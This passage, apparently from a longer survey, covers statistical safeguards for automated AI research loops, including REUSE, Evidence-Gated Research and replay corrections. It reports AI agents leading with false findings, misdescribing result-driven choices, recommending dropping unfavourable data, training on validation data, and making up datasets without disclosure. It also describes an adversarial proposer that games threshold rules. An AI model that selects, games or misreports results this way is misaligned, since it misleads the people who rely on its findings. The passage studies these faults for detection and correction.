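When results are closer, repeated runs are needed to tell them apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up programs, judging the same finished programs again moved the total score by about 1.5 points, while running the agents again gave a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.4 points. Most of the variation therefore probably came from the agents, though three runs are too few to establish the proportions.

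Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on methods for agents to improve their own prompts, skills or code. The new method typically led its strongest rival by 3.4 points, and none of the results included an estimate of variance. Using 1,030 runs of their own, they calculated that detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 runs of each method on the least noisy of four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run each on Terminal-Bench, the top-scoring of four methods would actually be the best only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. The maintainers of MLE-bench ask for at least three runs and a standard error, which is enough to reveal the noise but often not enough to settle a close ranking.

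Zeng and colleagues examined some gains that were far above the noise and traced many of them to flaws in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. After they repaired the flawed evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

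## Accepting many changes on the same evaluation data

A loop that runs for days usually has only one protected evaluation set, and may use it to decide whether to adopt hundreds of changes. Even if a useless change has only a 2% chance of passing its retest, a loop that retests 200 useless changes would adopt about four of them.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false adoption below 5% across 200 tests, the loop would require a p-value below 0.05/200, or 0.00025, for each change. But the correction only works if nobody used the evaluation data to choose the changes. The proposer breaks this condition whenever it builds on earlier scores, and its changes can then start to fit that particular data, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

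*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. It simulates an analyst with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Half the examples are in a training set and half in a holdout set, which is data kept back for testing. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. Nothing can predict coin flips more than 50% of the time, but this classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. That is 26 standard errors above chance, so it would pass a Bonferroni correction for any realistic number of tests. The analyst learned only a little from checking each attribute against the holdout set, but the classifier combined what was learned from 500 of these checks.

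### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 make a holdout set last longer by revealing less each time someone uses it.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, run by an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. When the analyst asks for a value, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both sets. If the two values agree to within a threshold, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two were close. If they disagree, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

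The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. If no single holdout example has much effect on the answers, an analyst can't learn enough from them to fit the holdout set. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions, as long as only a limited number reveal a disagreement.

In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. The threshold was 4 percentage points, so an answer could still be wrong by about that much, which is too imprecise for a loop looking for one-point gains. Dwork and colleagues also used weaker settings than their proof requires.

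*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The paper's algorithm publishes a new score only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the previous best score.

This works because scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.01, an entrant's best score can improve only about 100 times, however many entries they submit. The other replies are repeats, so few different sequences of replies are possible and an entrant can't learn much from them. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 increases the Ladder's worst-case error by about a quarter, compared with a tenfold increase for an ordinary leaderboard.

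The Ladder is less effective if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of agents that share their findings but receive separate scores would probably have the same problem.

### How REUSE counts possible histories

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE, a method for loops that have to keep using one evaluation set. In each round, the proposer suggests *K* challengers, and REUSE uses the sign test to compare each with the incumbent on the same questions. REUSE returns only which challenger it adopted, if any, and no scores from the evaluation set. The proposer can use development data freely.

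To pass, a challenger needs a very small p-value. REUSE starts with a total error budget α, the acceptable chance of making even one false adoption in the whole run, and gives each comparison the share

δ = α · *w* · *v* / (C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^(*p*+1))

Here *t* is the number of the current round and *p* is the number of earlier adoptions. The other terms are:

- *w* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) is the share of the budget for round *t*. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than 1, so nobody has to decide in advance how long the loop will run.
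- *v* = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)) divides the budget in the same way over the possible numbers of earlier adoptions.
- C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the earlier rounds ended in an adoption.
- *K*^(*p*+1) combines two counts. Any of the *K* challengers could have won in each of those *p* rounds, which gives *K*^*p* possibilities, and there are *K* more challengers to test now.

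The last two terms deal with adaptivity. If the proposer's random choices and development data are fixed, its next suggestions depend only on the adoption decisions it has seen. In principle, someone could write out a tree of every possible history of decisions and the challengers the proposer would suggest after each, without looking at the evaluation set. Every comparison in this tree is between two versions chosen independently of the evaluation data, so an ordinary test is valid for each comparison.

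The real loop follows one path through the tree, and the evaluation data influences which path. But the error shares of all the comparisons in the tree add up to at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, no comparison in the tree would produce a false adoption, and the loop makes none whichever path it takes.

This is also why REUSE hides the scores. With eight challengers, a decision to adopt one or none has nine possible outcomes. If the loop also returned each challenger's exact score on 10,000 questions, a single round would have about 10³² possible replies, and the tree would be far too big for the budget.

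Take α = 0.05, round 10, two earlier adoptions and *K* = 8. There are 36 ways to place the two adoptions among nine rounds and 64 ways to choose the winners, which makes 2,304 histories. With eight current challengers, that is 18,432 comparisons. The round and adoption shares are 1/110 and 1/12, so

δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 18,432) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

REUSE spends half of this on the adoption test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain.

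The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2*d* · ln(2/δ)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the share on which exactly one of the two versions is right. With *n* = 10,000 and *d* = 0.1, this is about 2 percentage points. A single test at the usual 5% level would need an observed gain of only about 0.5 points. Detecting a 0.5-point gain under REUSE at this stage would take about 165,000 questions.

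The smallest detectable gain keeps rising as a loop runs. If a loop tests one challenger at a time, as autoresearch does, and reaches its 700th test after 20 adoptions, the smallest gain it can detect with the same *n* and *d* is about 4.7 points. Real improvements shrink over a long run, so a loop that consults the protected set after every experiment would soon be unable to adopt anything.

A formula that requires less evidence might not be safe, because even yes-or-no decisions leak information. Sun and colleagues describe a proposer that attaches a useless tweak to each small, real improvement, with the improvement sized so that the change passes only if the tweak suits the evaluation questions. After many adoptions, the decisions reveal which tweaks suit the questions. The proposer then combines those tweaks into one change that passes despite having no real benefit. The researchers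 prove that this attack eventually defeats a broad class of threshold rules unless the required evidence grows at nearly the rate that REUSE uses. An ordinary language model may never find such a strategy, but the guarantee covers any proposer that sees only the decisions.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a forest dataset. The task was to use measurements such as elevation and soil type to predict whether a patch of land had one particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine-learning program. Each change could alter at most two settings, such as the learning rate or the choice of input columns.

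The program trained on 50,000 examples, and the proposer saw results on 20,000 development examples. The reused evaluation set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. An adoption counted as false if the change did not improve performance on another 50,000 examples, which no method could access. Every method ran 30 times with each evaluation-set size.

The first five methods in the table adopt the challenger with the largest gain on the evaluation set, however small the gain is. They differ in which earlier version the proposer edits or in what the proposer sees. The next two methods also require a p-value below a fixed limit. Final gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the starting program.

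| Method | False adoptions, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False adoptions, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Edit the incumbent, with the best earlier versions in view | 72 of 370 | 6.36 | 62 of 376 | 6.56 |
| Edit a version drawn from the whole archive | 34 of 193 | 3.89 | 18 of 217 | 4.03 |
| Edit one of the four best versions | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
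| Edit the best version in a random group | 71 of 370 | 6.46 | 44 of 373 | 6.37 |
| Test each challenger at 0.05 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni, 0.05/1,600 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The worst method, which edited one of the four best versions, had a false-adoption share of 20.7% with 2,000 examples. REUSE had no false adoptions, and its final gain was about as large as the largest gain from any other method.

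However, the false adoptions did little harm to the final program. The method that edited the incumbent did as well as REUSE in the end despite 75 false adoptions, probably because most of them changed accuracy very little. With 2,000 examples, the evaluation set overstated the method's final gain by only about 0.4 points. Someone who only wants a good final program would therefore lose little by using this method, but its list of helpful changes would not be reliable.

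Most of the reduction in false adoptions also came from having any test at all. With 2,000 examples, about 2% of the changes adopted under the ordinary 5% test were false adoptions. REUSE had none in 97, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so these runs can't show that it controls errors better than the ordinary test. REUSE's advantage is its guarantee, which the ordinary test lacks.

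Much of the large final gain came from a different search method. REUSE developed drafts on the development data and submitted one only after it passed a test there. In ten further runs with 2,000 examples, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. With one draft at a time, *K* is 1, and the fourth submission after two adoptions has δ = 7 × 10⁻⁵, tens of thousands of times the budget in the earlier calculation.

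Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one challenger on the protected evaluation set in every round. It made no false adoptions either, but it adopted fewer changes per run than the version with drafts: 1.0 compared with 3.2 with 2,000 examples, and 3.3 compared with 5.9 with 10,000. I think the most useful lesson for anyone building a loop is to save the protected set for a few substantial drafts.

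To check that the final test still mattered, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening, using only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine submitted changes that had no real benefit and adopted 47 good ones. When they removed the final test, the loop falsely adopted six changes.

REUSE also calculates a lower bound on total progress without extra data. Comparing the final program directly with the starting one gave an average lower bound of 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 with 10,000. The real gains were about 7 points, and the bound was correct in all 60 runs.

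### Why research agents often overfit less than they could

The theory covers the worst possible proposer. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied how Claude-based research agents behave in practice on eight tabular, image and language datasets. The agents searched for up to several hundred rounds using exact validation scores, and their results on hidden data stayed close to those scores throughout.

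Their explanation is that successful machine-learning strategies are short. An agent may receive hundreds of scores, but it often ends up with just a few familiar choices, such as a model size, an optimiser and a batch size. A handful of choices can't hold much information about individual validation examples.

They tested this by having a model compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the result from the prompt and the training data, without the validation set or the original code. The agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

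In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each submission had beaten the best so far. Their final results on hidden data were as good as or slightly better than with exact scores on all eight datasets. This is encouraging for REUSE, which also withholds scores, although REUSE doesn't reveal whether a small difference in score is a gain or a loss either.

The overfitting appeared when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Of 102 saved results, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the score on hidden data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Rebuilding the results from a short prompt correctly flagged all 38 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, so it is a useful check for any loop in which the agent might have had access to the validation data.

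These findings fit the Covertype results better than they first appear to. On Covertype, the evaluation set overstated the final gain only slightly, even though about a fifth of the adoptions under several methods were false. A small gap between validation and hidden scores is therefore weak evidence that each step was an improvement.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

REUSE fixes the number of evaluation questions in advance. A loop that can collect evidence one piece at a time could collect less by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value makes false positives more likely. An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

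One way to get an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. You start with $1. Each time the incumbent and the challenger disagree on a question, you bet a fifth of your money, at even odds, that the challenger is right. A win multiplies your money by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. After two wins and a loss, you have $1.15.

If the challenger is no better, it wins at most half of these disagreements, so you can't expect to make money from the game, whenever you stop. The chance that your money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20. A loop can therefore check the total after every question and accept the challenger once it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is no better. If the challenger really wins 60% of the disagreements, reaching $20 typically takes about 150 of them.

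A test that allows this freedom to stop needs stronger results to pass. In an earlier example, the challenger won 114 of 200 disagreements and the p-value was about 0.03, which would pass a 5% test. The betting e-value for the same results is only about 5. Even the best possible bet size, which nobody could have known beforehand, would have given about 7.

*PACE* (2026) uses a betting test like this to decide whether to adopt each change. Its guarantee covers each decision separately, so a loop that makes hundreds of decisions also needs a way to control errors across all of them.

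One option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. REUSE limits the chance of even one false adoption, whereas controlling the false discovery rate at 5% allows an occasional mistake among many good changes.

*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure called e-BH to decide which findings to accept from a fixed group. With 20 possible findings and a 5% limit, e-BH can accept five if each has an e-value of at least 20/(0.05 × 5), or 80. The procedure remains valid even if the findings depend on one another. The experimenter can use the results so far to decide which finding to test next, and in the paper's method more data never reverses an acceptance. But a research loop can't wait for a complete list of findings, because each change it adopts affects what it proposes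 next.

### How Evidence-Gated Research decides

Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, combines e-values with a rule for making adoption decisions one after another. Before the loop starts, someone declares the environments in which a change has to help, such as clean images and noisy images, and sets a practical margin for each. The decision then has four steps:

1. The loop freezes the challenger before it looks at any evidence for the decision.
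2. It compares the challenger with the incumbent on new evidence in each environment and calculates a separate e-value for each.
3. It takes the smallest of these e-values.
4. It adopts the challenger only if that e-value reaches a threshold.

Taking the minimum prevents a large gain in one environment from making up for a failure in another. If the challenger misses the margin in any environment, that environment's e-value averages at most 1. The minimum can't be larger than that e-value, so it is also a valid e-value, even if the results in different environments are related.

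The threshold comes from a method called e-LOND:

*q* = 1 / (α · γ · (*R* + 1))

Here α is the acceptable false discovery rate, γ is the share of the budget for this challenger, and *R* is the number of earlier adoptions. The shares add up to at most 1. Suppose α is 0.05 and 20 challengers get equal shares. Before any adoptions, a challenger needs an e-value of 400. After three adoptions, a challenger needs only 100, because one mistake would then be a quarter of the four adoptions instead of all of them.

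Guo's method lowers its threshold with each adoption, whereas REUSE becomes stricter. REUSE tests every challenger on the same questions, so each adoption reveals information about those questions. Guo's method relies on new evidence for each frozen challenger, so past adoptions can influence what the loop proposes without revealing the next test.

#### Deciding where to collect evidence

A challenger has to pass in every environment, so a clear failure in one makes more evidence from the others pointless. Guo compares three ways to allocate observations among environments. Stagewise EGR tests the environments in a fixed order and moves on only after the challenger reaches the threshold in the current one. EGR-ALLOC does the same but lets later environments use observations that earlier ones didn't need. A balancing rule assigns the next observation to the environment with the weakest evidence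 so far. All three are valid because they choose the next environment using only results they already have.

Guo used identical evidence to replay 600 comparisons between small neural networks. At a threshold of 20, Stagewise EGR found the same 65% of the real improvements with an average of 702 observations per challenger instead of 1,600. EGR-ALLOC found 67% with 716.

#### Testing on development data alone

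In Guo's main simulation, each program had two adjustable settings, one that could improve performance in both a development environment and an audit environment, and another that helped in development but hurt in the audit. The loop made 20 adoption decisions, choosing each challenger from 16 random variations. Guo ran the loop 5,000 times. An adoption counted as false if the change fell short of the margin in either environment.

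| Adoption rule | False discovery rate | Real improvements adopted | Final success rate in the audit | Observations per challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, development only | 0.624 | 91% | 0.493 | 240 |
| e-LOND, development only | 0.621 | 46% | 0.489 | 222 |
| Mean scores in both | 0.034 | 87% | 0.705 | 240 |
| Fixed test in both, with e-LOND | 0 | 19% | 0.641 | 240 |
| EGR-ALLOC | 0 | 25% | 0.657 | 154 |

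When e-LOND used only development data, its false discovery rate was 0.621, almost the same as with no error control. It correctly established that changes helped in development, but this did not show that they would help in the audit. Guo's formulas imply that the starting program succeeded about 55% of the time in the audit, so the loops that tested only in development ended with worse programs than they started with.

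Adding the audit environment solved most of the problem, even with a rule that simply compared means. That rule also produced a better final program than EGR-ALLOC, which missed three-quarters of the real improvements. In this simulation, the simpler rule was the better choice if a few false adoptions were acceptable, as they often are during the search.

The simple approach becomes riskier over a long run. In another simulation, no challenger was a real improvement. Guo used a valid two-environment test for each one but did not correct for the number of tests. By the 500th challenger, the chance of at least one false adoption was 99.9%.

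#### Letting decision evidence shape the challenger

Guo also tested what happens if a loop breaks the freezing rule. In each trial, the loop had 64 variants that did well in development but exactly met the margin in the audit, so none exceeded it as required. When the loop chose a variant before seeing the decision evidence, the variant's e-value reached 20 in 0.052% of trials. When the loop picked the variant that looked best on the decision evidence and judged it on the same evidence, the rate rose to 3.8%, about 73 times as high. Collecting new evidence after the choice lowered the rate to 0.063%.

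A threshold of 20 allows an error rate of up to 5% for a single test, so the 73-fold increase is less serious than it sounds. The frozen procedure's error rate was far below that limit, and with 64 variants the rate rose most of the way to it. The rate was 0.2% with four variants and 1% with 16, and more than 64 would increase it further. A loop should therefore treat any edit made after seeing the decision evidence as a new challenger, even if it looks like a small repair.

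### The cost of requiring more evidence

Strict rules can stop a loop from making progress. *PACE* tried a version that controlled the false discovery rate and found that it sometimes missed the genuine improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive proposed edit a smaller share of one error budget, and accepts that its rule may reject every edit indefinitely.

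Some of the loss is avoidable. Guo tested several methods for controlling errors across a sequence on the same e-values for 500 challengers, 5% of which were real improvements. e-LOND found 62% of the improvements, while two newer methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, each found about 89%. All three had measured false discovery rates below 0.1%. The rule that limited the chance of any false adoption found only 42%.

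The pieces of evidence also have to be independent, or each must at least give a fair test whatever came before. Guo simulated observations in closely related groups, like many questions about the same document. When the betting test treated every observation as new evidence, useless challengers reached the threshold 73% of the time. Combining each group into a single observation reduced this to 1.3%.

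For a training method such as the cap on weight updates, each independent piece of evidence is a pair of training runs with a new seed, not another passage scored by the same two models. Someone who bets half their money on each pair needs eight pairs to reach an e-value of 20 and 15 pairs to reach 400, even if the cap wins every time. With five-minute runs, that takes 80 or 150 minutes, but it would usually be infeasible for models that take a week to train. A bet that also used the size of each gain might need fewer runs.

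Neither REUSE nor Evidence-Gated Research includes a test on a large, realistic research loop. In the Covertype experiment, a small model proposed changes to settings from a fixed menu. Guo's studies used simulations, a small set of handwritten digits, and a generated dataset of 40,000 examples. In the digits study, the loop repeatedly drew its evidence from small fixed pools of images, so the guarantee applies only to those pools, and a change could still work better on those images than on new handwriting.

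## Correcting for the agent's choice of analysis

In REUSE and Evidence-Gated Research, someone chooses the method for comparing two versions before any results come in. Many studies leave more of the analysis open. For example, an agent given a dataset to test whether a job-training programme works must decide whom to include, which outcome to measure and which statistical model to fit. If it makes these choices after looking at the data, its p-value can be misleading even if its code is correct.

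### How an honest agent produces a false finding

Suppose the programme has no effect. An agent that tests 18 unrelated outcomes and reports the strongest result has about a 60% chance of reporting a false finding, for the same reason that the best of several useless challengers tends to look like an improvement.

The same problem can arise when the agent runs only one test. It might plot the data, notice that the programme seems to help women most, and test only women. With slightly different data, it would have tested men or parents instead. The log would contain only one test, but the p-value would be too small because the agent chose the group based on the same chance difference that the test then measured. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths.

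In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often current agents report false findings. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, recorded after 6 and 12 months. In a prompt that a well-meaning manager could easily have written, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", let it explore freely, and asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

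About 5% of the reports should have led with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The actual share was 98% for GPT-6-Luna, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. The tests themselves worked properly. In a related simulation, the researchers took analyses that Luna had chosen and ran them on thousands of new datasets with no effects, and only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant.

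Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded how such a search unfolds. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Each agent had a persona that either favoured or opposed immigration, was told to analyse the data rigorously, and could try ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged over the later rounds, and the agents' final picks widened the gap further. At one point, two agents had almost the same small negative estimate. The one that opposed immigration took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

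The two groups reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration was unrelated to attitudes. Yet when another AI model checked the agents' reports on this and three other topics for major errors, 86% passed.

Newer models resist this kind of steering. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona. But GPT-6-Luna also reported false findings in 97 of 99 simulated trials, so an agent that ignores a political persona may still select its results.

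### How the replay correction works

A person who has seen the data can't forget it and start again. An agent can, if someone resets it and gives it the original prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to find out how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value, *u*, and saves a program that runs only the analysis it chose.
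2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, for example a tenth of the participants each, and run the saved program on every one. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is *u* or lower, and unfavourable otherwise.
3. They reset the agent and replay it, with the original prompt, on subsamples of both kinds. Each replayed agent first commits to an analysis of its own. Only then does it see a description of the original analysis and say whether the two have the same statistical model and null hypothesis.
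4. They calculate *a*₁, the share of favourable replays that match the original, and *a*₀, the share of unfavourable replays that match. The corrected p-value is

*u* · *a*₁ / (*u* · *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) · *a*₀)

The denominator of this fraction is the overall rate at which the agent would choose the analysis if the null hypothesis were true, in which case a share *u* of datasets would be favourable. Dividing *a*₁ by this rate gives the selection multiplier, and the corrected p-value is *u* times the multiplier. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, *a*₁ and *a*₀ are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change.

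Suppose an agent reports that the programme helped women, with a p-value of 0.02. It chooses this analysis again in 30 of 100 favourable replays but only 10 of 100 unfavourable ones. The overall rate at which it chooses this analysis is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 10.4%. The multiplier is therefore 0.30/0.104, or 2.9, and the corrected p-value is 0.058. If the agent had chosen this analysis in only 12 of the favourable replays, the corrected p-value would have been 0.024.

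The data given to the replayed agents has to look like an ordinary dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues never include the same participant twice in a subsample, because an agent might notice the duplicates and behave differently. In early trials, agents noticed that the documentation gave the wrong sample size and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the numbers. The researchers now change the documentation to match each subsample.

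### False positives and missed effects

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the correction on a simple rule instead of an agent. The rule picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The correction, with 100 replays of each kind, reduced the false positive rate from 22% to 4.2%.

For Luna's simulated trials, 640 replays per analysis reduced the false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The researchers also took data from three published studies and assigned participants to a treatment that could not have had any effect, either by shuffling the real treatment or by inventing one. Luna reported significant results in 97% of these datasets, and the correction reduced the rate to 5.9%.

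Part of this success comes from a cautious default. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, Luna did not repeat its original analysis in any replay, so the correction had no matching replays to use and the result counted as not significant. This default prevents false positives, but it would also discard a real finding that the agent rarely reaches.

To see how many real effects the method misses, the researchers made the programme raise employment after 12 months by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points. They used 240 replays per analysis.

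| Method | Significant results, smaller effect | Significant results, larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test of employment chosen in advance | 79% | 99% |
| Agent's chosen analysis, run on new data | 68% | 98% |
| Replay correction | 49% | 88% |

The agent's uncorrected p-value was significant every time, but it was also significant nearly every time when the programme did nothing.

### The immigration and minimum-wage examples

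In the first of two applications, a user at a pro-immigration group asked Luna to lead with "the most compelling finding" on whether immigration reduces support for welfare. The data covered 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions and chose the one about support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate", although that estimate went against the user's politics. Luna described its look at the other questions as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the replays showed that its choice depended on the result.

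The second application used data that David Card and Alan Krueger collected in 1992 from 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania. Only New Jersey raised its minimum wage that year. The agent was prompted to report the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify. Luna estimated that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant.

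| Study and agent | Original p-value | Chosen again, favourable | Chosen again, unfavourable | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, GPT-6-Luna | 0.012 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 | 0.030 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
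| Minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

The immigration result remains significant after the correction. Luna's minimum-wage result has a corrected value below 0.05, but the upper confidence limit, which allows for the limited number of replays, is 0.052. The result is therefore no longer significant by the researchers' test.

In 97% of its minimum-wage replays, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lead with the most compelling result. It recognised the famous dataset in about a fifth of them, but hiding the names and years barely changed the multiplier. Sonnet still needs a correction, because it led with a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials.

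### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that nobody changes the prompt after seeing results, because it replays the agent but not the person using it. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes people asking an agent whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether it could find a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. Replaying only the first prompt would miss any requests the user made later. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days.

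The correction assumes that the agent selects in a similar way on smaller datasets. Suppose the programme also has a modest effect on earnings. On the full data, the agent might report employment only when it looks stronger than earnings. On a tenth of the data, noise could hide the earnings effect, and the replays would then measure a different kind of choice, however many were run.

The subsamples also come from the dataset that led the agent to its original choice, so they may share the features that led to that choice. Gunsilius and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort the selection rates, but the limit is loose at practical subsample sizes. If the agent would choose the analysis on 10% of datasets and each subsample contains a tenth of the data, the limit is 34 percentage points. The simulations are better evidence that the method works at these sizes.

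The correction depends on the agent reporting accurately. The saved program has to do what the agent says it does, and the agent has to judge correctly whether two analyses match. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had a stronger model check Luna's matches.

The correction works only if the agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis every time. The data also has to consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, which rules out time series for now.

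Replays can also be expensive. Miao and colleagues report that one agent analysis costs about $1.68 and takes about 15 minutes. At that price, correcting a single p-value would cost about $400 with 240 replays and about $5,000 with the 3,000 that Gunsilius and colleagues ran for Luna's minimum-wage result.

### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and apply a correction themselves, such as Bonferroni or the slightly less strict Holm method. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at what the four agents did in the simulated trials where every significant finding was false. The last three columns of the table show shares of the reports that led with a significant finding.

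| Agent | Median number of tests it counted | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected value in the opening | Gave no reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

The p-value that the agents returned for their main finding was always uncorrected. A program that collects these p-values would therefore record a false discovery even when the agent had explained the problem later in its report. A person reading the Claude models' reports would be misled less often, since the models opened more than half of them by stating that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction.

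Moving the corrected value to the top would not be enough, because Bonferroni and Holm control errors across a list of tests that someone fixed before seeing the data. The agent counts the tests it happened to run, and with other data it would have run different ones. On subsamples of the minimum-wage data, Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests.

Correcting for a list of analyses can overcorrect even when the list is too short. Sol counted 26 tests in its original analysis, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. A valid list would have to include every analysis Sol might report, and Sol reported 129 distinct ones across all the replays. Correcting for just 38 would raise the p-value to 1. The replay correction gave 0.053 because it adjusts only for how much Sol's choice of analysis depended on the data.

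Overcorrection also hides real effects. In 49 simulated trials, the programme did raise employment and Sol reported the same employment analysis. Of those 49 findings, 30 survived Sol's own correction, while 39 survived a correction based on how Sol selected that analysis in trials with no effect.

### Four faults in AI scientist systems

Choices other than the statistical model can also bias a study. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, two systems that carry out a whole study and write the paper. They invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data.

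**Poor benchmark choice.** Each system chose four of 20 test datasets, which had scrambled names and ranged from easy to very hard. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose from the easiest group 18% of the time when it had no other information, and 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.

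**Leakage** occurs when information from the test data gets into training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method without leakage could not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist used a smaller sample or made up its own dataset, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. The papers did not always disclose the switch.

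To test for metric misuse, the researchers gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently chose the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory was influenced more by the order of the instructions than by which measure looked better. In all 20 runs where one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure, even when the other would have looked better.

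The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both use a language model to pick the best of several candidate experiments, and this model can see the test scores. To test for selective reporting, the researchers took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that candidate before the switch, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

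*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much choosing by test score inflates results. Picking the best of ten model configurations this way raised the measured AUC by 0.04 on average, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Some of this gain is real improvement, since the baseline was a configuration picked at random.

#### Finding the faults from the paper or the logs

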